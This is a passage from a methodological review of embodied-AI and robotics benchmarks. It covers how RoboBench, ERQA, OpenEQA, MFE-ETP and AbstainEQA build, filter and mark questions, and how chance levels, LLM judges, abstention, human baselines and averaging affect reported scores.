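About two-thirds of the questions come from a shared pool of task recordings. Gemini drafts a summary of each recording and a list of steps with times. People correct the draft, and the team converts each step into a standard form such as pick_up(object). If a recording shows a robot putting a cup in a drawer, the team can ask for the whole plan from the first frame, for the next step partway through, or whether a given step is complete. The team takes the correct answer from what the robot did in the recording.

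The team made the other questions in several ways. It filled templates with the recording's data for questions about the type of robot. For questions about objects, a GPT model wrote the functional properties and wrong options, while people marked relative positions and the objects an instruction refers to. For questions about places to touch and paths of movement, the team annotated frames and turned the annotations into multiple-choice questions.

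The checks are more thorough than those in MFE-ETP or ERQA-Plus. At least one person reviews every annotation that a model helped to make, and researchers check that each question is clearly worded, can be answered and has a correct answer key. After this review, the remaining disagreement on a validation subset was below 4 per cent.

This figure is encouraging, but it isn't an error rate, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. A reviewer who starts from Gemini's draft is also more likely to accept a plausible mistake than one who starts from scratch.

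The human scores suggest that some problems remain. People familiar with robot manipulation scored 43.8 on objects' static attributes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.3. On predicting the next step for a one-armed robot, people scored 27.5 and the best model scored 52.0. Luo and colleagues call the human results an upper bound, but models exceeded them on both tasks. The models may be better at these tasks, but some valid human answers may also be marked wrong, because a recording shows only one way of doing something. If a cup and a plate both have to go into a cupboard, either could go first, but the key contains only the one the robot happened to move first, so a person who correctly names the other gets no credit.

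Ambiguity is a particular risk in the implicit instructions, such as "I'm thirsty". A language model wrote these from the scene and the explicit goal, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues then audited 50 of them to check whether the goal could be recovered from the scene. A judge that saw only the text gave an average score of 4.92 out of 5, but this can't mean much because the judge couldn't see the scene. A second judge, which saw the images, gave all 50 full marks.

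RoboBench's failure questions cover execution and planning. The execution failures come from real attempts by vision-language-action models in a public dataset called RoboMIND, and experts labelled what went wrong. Real planning failures are scarce, so Luo and colleagues made their own by taking correct plans and swapping an object, removing a step, changing the order or altering a condition. People then verified that each fault was identifiable and relevant to the task.

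Models diagnose planning mistakes far better than execution mistakes, but part of this gap may come from how the team made the questions rather than from what models understand about failure. A deliberate edit to a sensible plan tends to leave something visibly out of place, whereas a gripper that closes slightly off target may leave almost no trace in the image. Even without any images, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6 on the planning mistakes and 11.9 on the execution mistakes.

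### ERQA and its answer key

ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering) is much smaller than most of these tests but appears in many model reports. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025 with 400 multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind (2025) named it among 15 academic benchmarks for its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* still highlighted it in July 2026. Competitors such as Alibaba also report scores on it.

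The most detailed criticism of ERQA comes from the BAAI FlagEval Team (2025) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which built a replacement, *ERQA+* (a different benchmark from ERQA-Plus). The team objects that no ERQA question has more than four options and that many have only two, typically yes and no. If half the questions had two options and half had four, random guessing would score 37.5 per cent, slightly more than the 36.0 per cent scored by the weakest model in the team's comparison.

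They also object that most of the images come from general datasets, including street views, and that only a few show what a robot or a person wearing a camera would see. Models may have been trained on these images, or even on the questions. Yang and Fernando, who reused 630 of ERQA's images, describe their collection as robot-centric, so the two teams disagree about what the test contains.

None of this shows that any of ERQA's answers are wrong, but there appears to be no published audit of its answer key, so its error rate is unknown. ERQA has 400 questions, so each is worth a quarter of a percentage point. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model leads its starting model by two points, or eight questions, and a few errors in the key could matter in a comparison that close.

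Scores differ even more between laboratories. Dang and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 70.5 on ERQA, while BAAI FlagEval measured 66.0 for the preview version. Dang and colleagues measured 45.3 for GPT-5.2, while BAAI FlagEval measured 59.3 for the older GPT-5. A 14-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is unlikely, so the two teams probably ran the test differently. An audit would still be useful, but it wouldn't make scores from separate reports comparable.

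### What happens when a team drops the easy questions

Many teams finish by testing their questions on existing models and removing any that are too easy. Luo and colleagues removed every question that all their models answered correctly. They kept questions that all the models failed, once a person had confirmed that each was solvable and its answer key was right. Removing the easy questions makes sense for ranking those models, since a question they all get right can't separate them.

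The removal does change the scores, though. Suppose a share *d* of the questions is easy enough for every model in the filter. A model in that group with an original score of *s* now scores

(*s* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

Suppose a filter removes the 300 questions out of 1,000 that every model answers correctly. A strong model that answered 800 correctly now has 500 out of 700, so its score drops from 80 per cent to 71. A weak model that answered 500 correctly now has 200 out of 700, so its score drops from 50 per cent to 29. The models and their ranking are unchanged, but both scores are lower and the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43. Low scores on such a test are therefore partly due to the filter.

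The filter also raises the proportion of questions with wrong answer keys. Good models will tend to miss a question whose key is wrong, so the filter will keep it. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 original questions have wrong keys, and none of these is among the 300 that every model solved. Removing those 300 raises the error rate from 4 per cent to 5.7 per cent. Reviewing the questions that all models fail, as Luo and colleagues did, catches some of these errors, but not a wrong key that one weak model happened to match.

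Filtering can slightly favor models that weren't used to choose which questions to drop. The models used for filtering, by definition, answered every dropped question correctly. Suppose one of them and a new model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 300 questions are dropped. The filtering model has 500 correct answers among the remaining 700 and scores 71.4%. If the new model missed 15 of the dropped questions, it has 515 correct answers among the remaining 700 and scores 73.6%, about two points higher.

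The Beijing team filtered its questions for *ERQA+* more strictly. People wrote each question from frames of recent robot and first-person videos, and kept it only if at least two of six small models got it wrong. After two rounds of review, the team removed questions that GPT-5 mini could guess from the text alone. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main objects in each scene, and tried to remove questions that a language model could answer from that list. Finally, they dropped questions that three weaker models all answered correctly, and cut some overrepresented categories down. Many of the remaining 800 questions require sorting, matching or counting, which also makes them harder to guess.

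| Model | ERQA | ERQA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 66.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 | 59.3 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8 | 21.5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 36.0 | 15.0 |

The lower scores have several causes, since the pictures and question types also differ. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is somewhat suspect. It trails GPT-5 by two points on ERQA and by ten on the new test, from which the team tried to remove questions that could be answered from Gemini's descriptions alone. GPT-5 wrote none of those descriptions, though a smaller model in its family was used to guess the answers from the text.

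The table also shows how much the difficulty of such a test depends on the models used to filter it. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points on ERQA and by 22 points on the filtered test. The filters selected questions that were difficult for a handful of models from 2025, so a model that had overcome some of those difficulties gained many points at once. A team can filter again with newer models, but then the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

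Easy questions can also show whether a model has lost basic abilities, even when they don't help rank models. A model trained further to control a robot may lose abilities that every model used to have, such as telling an open door from a closed one, and a benchmark that has dropped the questions testing those abilities can't detect the loss.

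## How answers are marked

A benchmark needs a rule for comparing replies with its answer key. The table below lists MFE-ETP's six answer formats, plus two used by other benchmarks, numerical estimates and points in an image. Guessing works much better in some formats than in others, so a score of 40 per cent is below chance on yes/no questions but far above chance when a model has to sort four frames.

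| Format | Usual marking rule | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | reply matches the key | 1/2 |
| Single choice from *K* options | chosen option matches the key | 1/*K* |
| Several correct choices from *K* options | all the right options and no wrong ones | 1/(2^*K* − 1) |
| Sorting *n* frames | whole order matches the key | 1/*n*! |
| Open wording | a person or model compares the reply with a reference | none, so teams use a blind baseline |
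| Numerical estimate | credit falls as the error grows | none, but a constant guess gives a baseline |
| Point in an image | point falls inside a marked region | the region's share of the image |
| Whole plan | a person or model judges whether it would work | close to zero |

### Choosing and sorting

When questions have different numbers of options, the chance level of the whole test is the average of 1/*K*. In *Answering Without Arriving*, 175 questions have two options, 245 have three and 380 have four, so uniform guessing should score

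(175/2 + 245/3 + 380/4) / 800 = 33.0 per cent.

A chance-corrected score shows how far a model has got from guessing towards a perfect score. If *s* is the score and *c* is the chance level, the corrected score is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

One agent in the same study scored 45.5 per cent. Its corrected score is (0.455 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330), or about 0.19, so it got less than a fifth of the way from 33.0 per cent to a perfect score.

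Correcting for guessing matters most when comparing question formats. In MFE-ETP, GPT-4V scored 83.0 per cent on recognising whether a goal had been met, a yes/no question, and 34.9 per cent on naming objects in its own words. The correction lowers the first score to 66 per cent. If the chance of naming an object by luck is roughly zero, the second score barely changes, and the gap between them shrinks from 48 percentage points to 31.

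However, the formula corrects only for uniform guessing, and a model can guess better than that. On the questions in *Answering Without Arriving* about how many rooms the robot had entered, a model that always gave the most common answer would score 39.7 per cent.

Scores can also fall below chance. On MFE-ETP's goal questions, four of the six models scored between 24 and 42 per cent, while random guessing would score about 50. Formatting errors may be one cause. Zhang and colleagues note that every model sometimes ignored the required answer format, and that MiniGPT-4, which had the lowest goal score, did so most often. Low scores could also result if a model nearly always answered "yes" when most of the correct answers were "no". The published scores don't separate these causes, so they are poor evidence about whether the weaker models could recognise a finished task.

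Scores on questions with several correct choices depend heavily on the marking rule. MFE-ETP uses this format for object properties, and for step sequences where more than one order is reasonable. Suppose a question lists all nine functional properties and the key for an apple is "grabbable" and "sliceable". Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model that picks only "grabbable" scores zero. If each property is marked separately, the same answer scores eight out of nine, and a model that selects nothing scores seven. Zhang and colleagues don't state which rule they used, so it is hard to judge how good GPT-4V's 58.1 per cent on properties is.

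Sorting questions involve a similar trade-off between giving partial credit and keeping the chance score low. Four frames have 24 possible orders, so a random guess is exactly right about 4 per cent of the time. Under exact-order marking, a model that swaps only the last two frames gets zero, although it has five of the six pairs in the right order. Marking each pair separately would give it credit for those five, but would raise the chance score to 50 per cent.

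MFE-ETP's temporal score combines frame-sorting questions with yes/no questions about what an action changes. Zhang and colleagues give no chance levels, but if half the questions were of each type and every sorting question had four frames, guessing would score about 27 per cent. The six models scored between 20 and 30 per cent, so even the best score could be luck.

### Numbers and points

Exact matching is too strict for questions such as how far the table is from the door. VSI-Bench (2024), a benchmark of spatial questions about videos of rooms, uses **mean relative accuracy** instead. It compares the relative error of an estimate with ten limits, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent in steps of five points, and the score is the share of limits that the error stays below. If *y* is the true value and *ŷ* is the estimate, then

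MRA = (1/10) × the number of values of *θ* for which |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y* < 1 − *θ*,

where *θ* takes the values 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95.

If the true distance is 4 metres and the model answers 3.5, the relative error is 12.5 per cent. That is below eight of the ten limits, so the answer scores 0.8. An answer of 6 metres has an error of exactly 50 per cent and scores zero. An answer of 2.1 metres scores 0.1, even though it is off by a larger factor than 6 metres is, so the rule slightly favours underestimates. For very small counts, only an exact answer scores. If there are two chairs, both "one" and "three" score zero.

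The fairest baseline for numerical questions is a constant guess, such as the typical distance in the dataset, because there are no answer options from which to calculate a chance score. A constant guess can score quite well when most rooms are about the same size.

When the answer is a point in an image, a common rule is to accept any point inside a region that a person has outlined. If a door handle covers 40 by 20 pixels of an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a random point hits it about 0.3 per cent of the time. The rule gives a point just outside the outline the same mark as a point on the opposite wall. It can also accept a point on the handle where a gripper would slip off.

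When Luo and colleagues offer a list of candidate points instead, marking is trivial. The task is also easier than a working robot's, because one candidate is always right and the robot gets no such list.

### Open answers and LLM-Match

With open wording, the marker has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. OpenEQA's rule, LLM-Match, turns the marks from 1 to 5 into a percentage. If *σ* is the mark for one answer and there are *N* answers,

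*C* = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*σ* − 1)/4 × 100 per cent.

The score is the average of (mark − 1) / 4 across all answers, expressed as a percentage. Four answers with marks of 5, 5, 3 and 1 contribute 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the score is 62.5 per cent. A model with only wrong answers, each marked 1, scores zero, whereas dividing the marks by 5 without subtracting 1 would give it 20 per cent.

A mark of 3 is worth half a correct answer, and the reason for giving it isn't always clear. In the marking prompt that Majumdar and colleagues published, one sample question is "Who is standing at the table?", the reference answer is "woman", and the reply "Jessica" gets a 3. The reply implies a woman, but nothing in the sample shows that this is her name, so half credit is generous for a detail the model may have made up.

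The marker doesn't receive the recording, so it can't accept a correct answer that the reference answer omits. For instance, a toaster may be both right of the stove and left of the fridge. Majumdar and colleagues therefore collected four more answers for each question about where something is, and the marker accepts any of the five.

In the active setting, OpenEQA also multiplies each answer's credit by *l*/max(*p*, *l*), where *p* is the number of steps the agent took and *l* is the number in a reference route. A correct answer after 200 steps, when the reference route has 40, earns 20 per cent of full credit. GPT-4V scored 41.8 for correctness but only 7.5 for efficiency, mostly because the agent explored without regard to the question.

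### How well model markers agree with people

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to mark everything except plans. As a check, five people also marked GPT-4V's answers, and the paper reports an agreement of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the average marks for each aspect are enough to reproduce that figure, so it only shows that GPT-3.5 and the people agreed on which aspects were hard. Within an aspect, marking errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

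Even the average scores from GPT-3.5 and the human markers differ considerably. GPT-3.5 gave GPT-4V 52.3 per cent on spatial perception, while the human markers gave it 64.8. On temporal perception, GPT-3.5 gave it 30.0 and the human markers 21.7. These differences affect the paper's conclusions, because MiniCPM, an open model, scored 65.5 per cent on spatial perception and so appears to beat GPT-4V by 13 points. If GPT-3.5 marked MiniCPM's answers accurately, human marking of GPT-4V would reduce that lead to less than a point. Many of the spatial questions are single choice, and a short program that compared the chosen option with the key would have marked those more reliably.

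Majumdar and colleagues tested their marker, GPT-4, much more carefully. Four people scored 300 answers without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and theirs was 0.91, about the same as between one person's scores and the others'. A third of the answers came from people and a third from a model without images, so many were easy to tell apart. On 100 answers from GPT-4V alone, the correlation was 0.88. With GPT-3.5 as the marker, it was only 0.61 on the same answers, which is another reason to doubt the open-wording scores in MFE-ETP.

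A marker's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if the marker is too lenient. Suppose it gives every wrong answer a 2 instead of a 1. The ranking of the answers and the correlation could stay the same, but a model with only wrong answers would score 25 per cent. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found a similar problem in text-only tests, where some markers that agreed well with people still gave total scores up to five points away from the human ones. Markers, especially small models, tended to accept answers when in doubt, and a few could be fooled by a reply of "Yes" or "Sure". Markers also caught completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones.

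Newer automatic markers agree closely with people on some tests. In *MemEye* (2026), a test of visual memory, GPT-5.2 and one person gave the same verdict on 69 of 71 answers. Both disagreements were about the same route, which the answer key described by appearance and the model being tested described by landmarks. *CityEQA* (2025), an outdoor version of the task, reports a correlation of 0.85 between its marker and two people on 100 answers. Both samples are small, and it is easier to agree on whether an answer is right or wrong than on a mark out of five.

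Cheaper models are riskier markers. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several models' marks with people's marks on the same kind of answers. The correlation with people's marks was 0.89 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for Qwen3-14B and 0.68 for a Qwen2.5 model. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026), a test about mistakes in first-person videos, averages the marks of two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. It limits the models to comparing meanings, which should help. Averaging also reduces random errors, but not errors the two models share.

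*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people when scoring subjective qualities. Objective criteria are easier to score, according to the paper, and most embodied questions are fairly objective. Still, a team that reports only how well its model markers agree with each other omits the more important comparison, which is how well they agree with people.

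*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists other known biases: model markers tend to give higher marks to answers that are long, neatly formatted, free of expressions of doubt, or from their own model family. The last bias is a concern for OpenEQA, where GPT-4 marks GPT-4V's answers. The bias against doubt is a concern for any robot that should admit uncertainty.

### Whole plans

Plans are the hardest answers to mark, because many plans can work. Zhang and colleagues had experienced AI researchers give a 1 to any plan that was reasonable and could guide the robot to the goal, and a 0 to the rest. Under this rule, GPT-4V succeeded on 19 of 100 tasks with general descriptions. Human markers can accept a sensible plan that nobody anticipated, but they can also overlook a broken condition in a long list, such as grasping the pie while still holding the apple. The paper gives no figure for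 how often two markers agreed about a plan.

The single mark also does not show how close a plan came to being correct. If the eleven-step freezer plan lacks only its last step, closing the door, it presumably gets the same 0 as a nonsensical plan.

Luo and colleagues give partial credit. For each task in RoboBench, people draw a graph of the required steps, with arrows showing which steps must come before others. A model marker then works out two scores:

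- **Node correctness** is the share of required steps that appear in the plan with the right action, object and details.
- **Task completion** is the share of required changes in the scene, such as "drawer open", that the plan would bring about. The marker starts from the first image, goes through the plan step by step, checks whether each step is possible, and updates its description of the scene.

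The marker expresses each share on a scale from 0 to 10, rounded down, and the final score is the sum divided by 20.

In the freezer task, a plan that omits the last step, closing the freezer, has ten of the eleven required steps and scores 9 out of 10 for them. Suppose the required changes are that the freezer opens, the apple is inside, the pie is inside and the freezer closes. The plan achieves three of these four and scores 7 out of 10, so its final score is 16/20, or 0.8. This seems fairer than 0, although the food would still spoil because the freezer is left open.

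Now suppose the plan lacks the step that opens the freezer. It still has ten of the eleven steps and gets 9 for node correctness. If the marker notices that none of the food can go into a closed freezer and gives 0 for task completion, the final score is still 0.45.

Both shares count only what the key requires, so unnecessary steps don't lower the score unless they undo something. A plan that also put the dinner plates in the freezer could score 1.0, though a person would probably reject it. But a plan to carry both foods over on a tray would lose marks for steps missing from the graph. The "simulation" is a language model's description of what would happen, with no physics, so the marker could approve putting a large pie into a full freezer.

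Despite these problems, the method agrees with people better than simpler ways of marking with a model do. Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.73 for a model that rates qualities such as how rational a plan is.

They also tested whether the choice of marker matters by having four models mark 200 plans. Agreement was 0.948 for node correctness and 0.854 for the composite measure of plan completion, but these figures describe the reliability of the four models' average. The standard conversion to a single marker gives about 0.82 and 0.59. Matching steps is therefore fairly dependable, while judging the outcome of a plan depends much more on which model does it.

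Errors in the graph can also change how models rank. Luo and colleagues deleted 5 per cent of the reference steps for 30 plans and marked the plans again. GPT-5's completion score rose from 66.6 to 75.0, while Claude's fell from 70.3 to 65.5, which reversed their order. Gemini stayed first. With so few plans, the exact changes are partly noise, but a lead of a few points on this measure is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

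### Replies that can't be scored

Automatic marking of multiple-choice questions requires a program to find the chosen letter in the reply. Sometimes there isn't one, and the team has to decide whether to count the question as wrong or leave it out. The share of questions with a usable answer is called **parse coverage**, and it links the two possible scores:

score over all questions = parse coverage × score on usable answers.

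An agent's accuracy can differ widely depending on whether it is calculated over usable answers or all questions. In *Answering Without Arriving*, one agent produced usable answers to 128 of the 800 questions and got 54 of those right, so it scored 42.2 per cent on the usable answers and 6.8 per cent on all the questions.

The agent scored 6.8 per cent on all 800 questions and 42.2 per cent on the 128 it answered, but neither score measures how well it answers questions. The software asked the questions only after the agent announced that it had finished searching. In 168 of the 200 runs the agent got stuck first, which, at four questions per run, accounts for all 672 missing answers. The 6.8 per cent is far below the chance level of 33.0 because the agent had no opportunity to guess on the unanswered questions. The 42.2 per cent covers only the runs in which the agent announced that it had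 finished, which may not be typical. If it had guessed uniformly on the unanswered questions, it would have scored about 34 or 35 per cent overall. Reports should give both scores and the share of questions answered, and explain why answers are missing.

The usual cause is that a model writes a paragraph when the instructions require a letter. Counting that as wrong is defensible if another program has to read the output, as in a robot. But the score then measures both whether the model follows the format and the ability the question is meant to test.

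### Declining to answer

Sometimes the best reply is that the model can't tell, but OpenEQA counts declining to answer as wrong, so a model loses nothing by guessing. When a model that had visual information declined, Majumdar and colleagues replaced its reply with a guess from a language model that had no visual input.

Substituting guesses had a large effect on some scores. Majumdar and colleagues report that one system, in which GPT-4 read a text description of the objects in the building, scored 36.5 with the guesses and 18.5 without them. About half of its published score therefore came from answers written without any information about the building. GPT-4V declined less often, and its score fell only from 49.5 to 46.7 without them. The scoring rule in *EgoErrorVQA* discourages declining even more directly, since a wrong answer gets a 1 and no response gets a 0.

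One traditional way to discourage guessing is to subtract marks for wrong answers. With *K* options, a penalty of 1/(*K* − 1) for each mistake makes uniform guessing worth zero on average, the same as leaving the question blank. For a robot, the penalty should also depend on the harm a wrong answer could cause. Wu and colleagues give the example of an elderly person who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that answers that it is dry without having been in the bathroom.

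AbstainEQA tests whether models decline to answer when they should. In a preliminary step, 50 people watched videos of indoor spaces and supplied 500 questions, and the researchers judged that 32.4 per cent of these lacked information needed for an answer. The benchmark itself pairs OpenEQA's 1,636 questions with the same number of unanswerable ones. Some require opening something or depend on personal taste. Others are ambiguous, lack the necessary evidence, or assume something false, such as that a teddy bear is on the bed when it isn't.

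The main measure is **recall**, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. People scored 91.2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models, scored 42.8 per cent, GPT-5 scored 22.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.0 per cent.

A model that declines every question gets 100 per cent recall, so recall needs to be read with **precision**, the share of a model's refusals that were justified. When Wu and colleagues warned one Qwen model that some questions might call for declining, its recall rose from 28.6 to 75.9 per cent, but its precision fell from 76.9 to 56.8 per cent. It was still right about whether to decline only about 60 per cent of the time. With a more detailed warning, an exploring agent reached 99.5 per cent recall and 49.9 per cent precision, almost exactly what declining every question would produce.

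Training on examples raised the accuracy of a similar model's decisions to 86.5 per cent, but a simple classifier that saw only the wording of the questions reached 85.9 per cent. People had written the unanswerable questions specially, and many could be recognised by words such as "who". A model could therefore score highly on this benchmark by recognising a style of question, without checking what the robot has seen.

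### What people score

A human reference score helps to show how much of a model's shortfall is due to the model. OpenEQA's is 86.8, from two people who watched the recordings and answered the same questions as the models, with the same marking. Majumdar and colleagues report that people scored 98.7 on the state of objects, such as whether they were open or closed, but only 77.3 on where things were. Locating an object after watching a video is unlikely to be that difficult, so much of the gap is probably due to correct descriptions that matched none of the five reference answers. Models presumably lose marks the same way, which makes 77 a better standard than 100 for judging GPT-4V's 42.0 on location.

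Scores often differ slightly between versions. Majumdar and colleagues report 85.9 for people and 48.5 for GPT-4V in Meta's announcement, but 86.8 and 49.6 in their paper.

RoboBench's human scores are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues report a human score of 54.5 on long plans, and 14 of the 18 models score higher. GPT-5.4 scores 73.7 without any images. People with a background in robotics are unlikely to be worse at planning household tasks than a model that can't see the room. More plausibly, the marking rewards plans with the same actions and level of detail as the answer key, which models reproduce more readily. The human scores may also reflect a different task, since the description of the human study says that, for planning questions, people judged whether a candidate plan would work rather than writing one.

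MFE-ETP has no human reference score because nobody in the study took the test, yet its abstract states that models "significantly lag behind human-level performance". The appendix has a row labelled "Human", with figures such as 84.0 for goals and 21.7 for temporal perception, but these are the marks that Zhang and colleagues' five annotators gave to GPT-4V's answers to check GPT-3.5's marking. People would very likely do better than GPT-4V's 19 per cent on everyday plans, but the size of the gap is unknown.

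## How many scores become one

GPT-4V scores 52.4 per cent overall on MFE-ETP. That figure combines scores for naming objects, sorting frames, recognising finished tasks and several other skills, so it depends on how much each one counts. Benchmark teams can choose among several kinds of average.

A **question average** adds up the marks for all the questions and divides by the number of questions, so an aspect with more questions counts for more. An **aspect average** first gives each aspect a score and then averages those scores, so every aspect counts equally however many questions it has. A **capability average** adds another stage: it averages the aspects within each capability, then averages the capabilities. If aspect *a* has *nₐ* questions and a score of *sₐ*, then

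question average = sum of (*nₐ* × *sₐ*) / sum of *nₐ*,

aspect average = sum of *sₐ* / number of aspects,

capability average = sum of the capabilities' own aspect averages / number of capabilities.

OpenEQA averages scores over all questions, and ERQA-Plus apparently does the same. Yang and Fernando report an overall accuracy of 83.4 per cent on ERQA-Plus for the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B. ERQA-Plus has so few social questions that, with this kind of average, a model could get them all wrong and lose less than one percentage point. Yang and Fernando also publish scores by category, which show persistent weaknesses in areas such as spatial reasoning and inferring intentions.

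MFE-ETP averages its aspect scores. Luo and colleagues give RoboBench no overall total, only a separate average for each of its five dimensions. For perception, affordance and failure analysis, this is the plain mean of the task scores. In a RoboBench total, it would matter whether questions or dimensions were weighted equally, because questions about instructions and planning make up 69 per cent of the test but only two of its five dimensions. Dang and colleagues avoid part of this problem in RynnBrain-Bench by balancing the number of questions across the sub-capabilities within each part, which brings the question average close to the average over sub-capabilities.

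### Recalculating MFE-ETP's total

The table shows the scores Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 for the two best models in their study. The capability average in the last row is a new calculation from those scores.

| Capability | Aspect | GPT-4V | MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object understanding | type | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| | property | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| Spatio-temporal perception | spatial | 52.3 | 65.5 |
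| | temporal | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Task understanding | relevant object | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| | operation knowledge | 71.2 | 82.7 |
| | step sequence | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| | goal | 83.0 | 63.0 |
| **Aspect average (published)** | | **52.4** | **51.9** |
| **Capability average (recalculated)** | | **49.6** | **50.5** |

GPT-4V's eight scores add up to 419.4, an average of 52.4. Task understanding has four of the eight aspects, so it gets half the weight, while object understanding and spatio-temporal perception get a quarter each. These weights follow from how many aspects Zhang and colleagues divided each capability into, and nothing in the paper's account of planning explains why task understanding should count twice as much as spatio-temporal perception.

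The capability average instead gives each capability a third of the weight. GPT-4V scores 46.5 on object understanding, 41.2 on spatio-temporal perception and 61.0 on task understanding, which average 49.6. MiniCPM scores 48.8, 46.1 and 56.5, which average 50.5. This weighting reverses the order of the two models, although their answers and marks are the same.

MiniCPM leads GPT-4V by 2.3 points on object understanding and by about 5 on spatio-temporal perception, while GPT-4V leads by 4.5 on task understanding. If the first two capabilities are weighted equally, GPT-4V comes out ahead only when task understanding has more than about 44 per cent of the total weight. Third place also depends on which average is used. BLIP-2 beats MiniGPT-4 by 28.0 to 26.4 on the aspect average but loses by 25.5 to 27.1 on the capability average.

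Averaging over all questions requires knowing how many each aspect has, which can be partly inferred from the percentages. All six models' scores on operation knowledge correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 52, such as 37 for GPT-4V and 43 for MiniCPM. Their step-sequence scores are consistent with 184 questions. Both aspects have a weight of one eighth, so one answer about operation knowledge changes the total about 3.5 times as much as one about step sequence.

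The same method suggests 70 questions on relevant objects, 100 on goals and 120 on temporal perception. Across the five aspects counted so far, GPT-4V has 16 more correct answers than MiniCPM. The remaining 388 of the 914 question-answering cases cover type, property and spatial perception. If they were divided equally among those three aspects, MiniCPM would get about 23 more right than GPT-4V and finish slightly ahead overall. So MiniCPM would probably also have the higher average across questions, though this depends on inferred counts.

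### How precise the total is

Before rounding, GPT-4V leads by about 0.45 points. Two more correct answers about operation knowledge would raise a model's total by about 0.48 points, so the lead could easily come from which questions happened to be in the test.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that the team could have asked. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

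SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

and the 95 per cent interval is *s* ± 1.96 × SE. For GPT-4V's operation knowledge, *s* is 0.712 and *n* is 52, so the standard error is 6.3 points and the interval runs from about 59 to 83 per cent.

An average of eight independent scores has a smaller error than most of its parts, because some of the errors cancel out:

SE of total = (1/8) × √(sum of the eight squared standard errors).

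Using the inferred question counts and splitting the remaining 388 questions equally gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for GPT-4V and 1.6 for MiniCPM, so each total is uncertain by about 3.2 points in either direction. The difference between the two scores has a larger standard error, √(1.65² + 1.63²) or about 2.3 points, so the 95% interval for GPT-4V's 0.45-point lead runs from roughly −4.1 to +5.0. MiniCPM's 0.9-point lead on the capability average is just as uncertain. The MFE-ETP results are best read as a tie between the two models on its questions, and Zhang and colleagues describe MiniCPM as performing close to GPT-4V.

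This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Models tend to score low on the same questions, and taking the difference on each question removes that shared variation. If the two models' marks had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for GPT-4V's lead would narrow to about −2.8 to +3.7, which still includes zero. Computing the actual interval requires each model's mark on every question, which a table of averages doesn't include.

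Related questions widen the interval again. MFE-ETP's cases come from 100 household tasks, so many of them share a kitchen or even a frame, and a model that can't make out the pie may lose several marks for one failure. To account for this, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

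The formula also fails for very small categories. If a model answers all 15 social questions in ERQA-Plus correctly, *s*(1 − *s*) is zero and the interval has no width, although 15 questions are too few to show that the model never makes a social mistake. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, is about 80 to 100 per cent for 15 correct answers out of 15.

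None of these intervals accounts for marking errors. Using the human markers' score for GPT-4V's spatial answers instead of the score GPT-3.5 gave them would alone raise GPT-4V's total by 1.6 points, more than three times its lead.

### When strength in one part can't make up for weakness in another

Averaging assumes that a gain in one part makes up for an equal loss in another. GPT-4V's 20-point lead on recognising goals cancels its 13-point deficit on spatial perception and part of its deficit elsewhere. Averaging is reasonable for smart glasses that answer a mixture of questions, because each correct answer is useful by itself, but much less reasonable for a plan that fails if any step fails.

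Suppose the freezer task requires a model to recognise the pie, judge whether it is within reach, and know that the freezer has to be open. One model gets these right 90, 90 and 30 per cent of the time, and another gets each right 70 per cent of the time. Both average 70. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of getting everything right is the product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24 per cent for the uneven model,

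0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34 per cent for the even one.

Mistakes often aren't independent. A dark image may cause all three at once, and when failures overlap like this, the chance of success is higher than the product of the three scores. But it can never be higher than the lowest score, so the uneven model succeeds at most 30 per cent of the time and the even one at most 70 per cent. The lowest score is therefore a useful check on any average when every part is necessary.

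RoboBench's failure questions show how much the way scores are combined can matter. GPT-5 scores 80.6 on planning mistakes and 19.9 on execution mistakes, for an average of 50.2. RoboBrain 2.5, the small model trained for robotics, scores 46.5 and 43.7, for an average of 45.1. GPT-5 has the higher average but a much lower minimum. A team whose robot plans well but makes execution mistakes, such as dropping objects, would probably be better served by RoboBrain 2.5.

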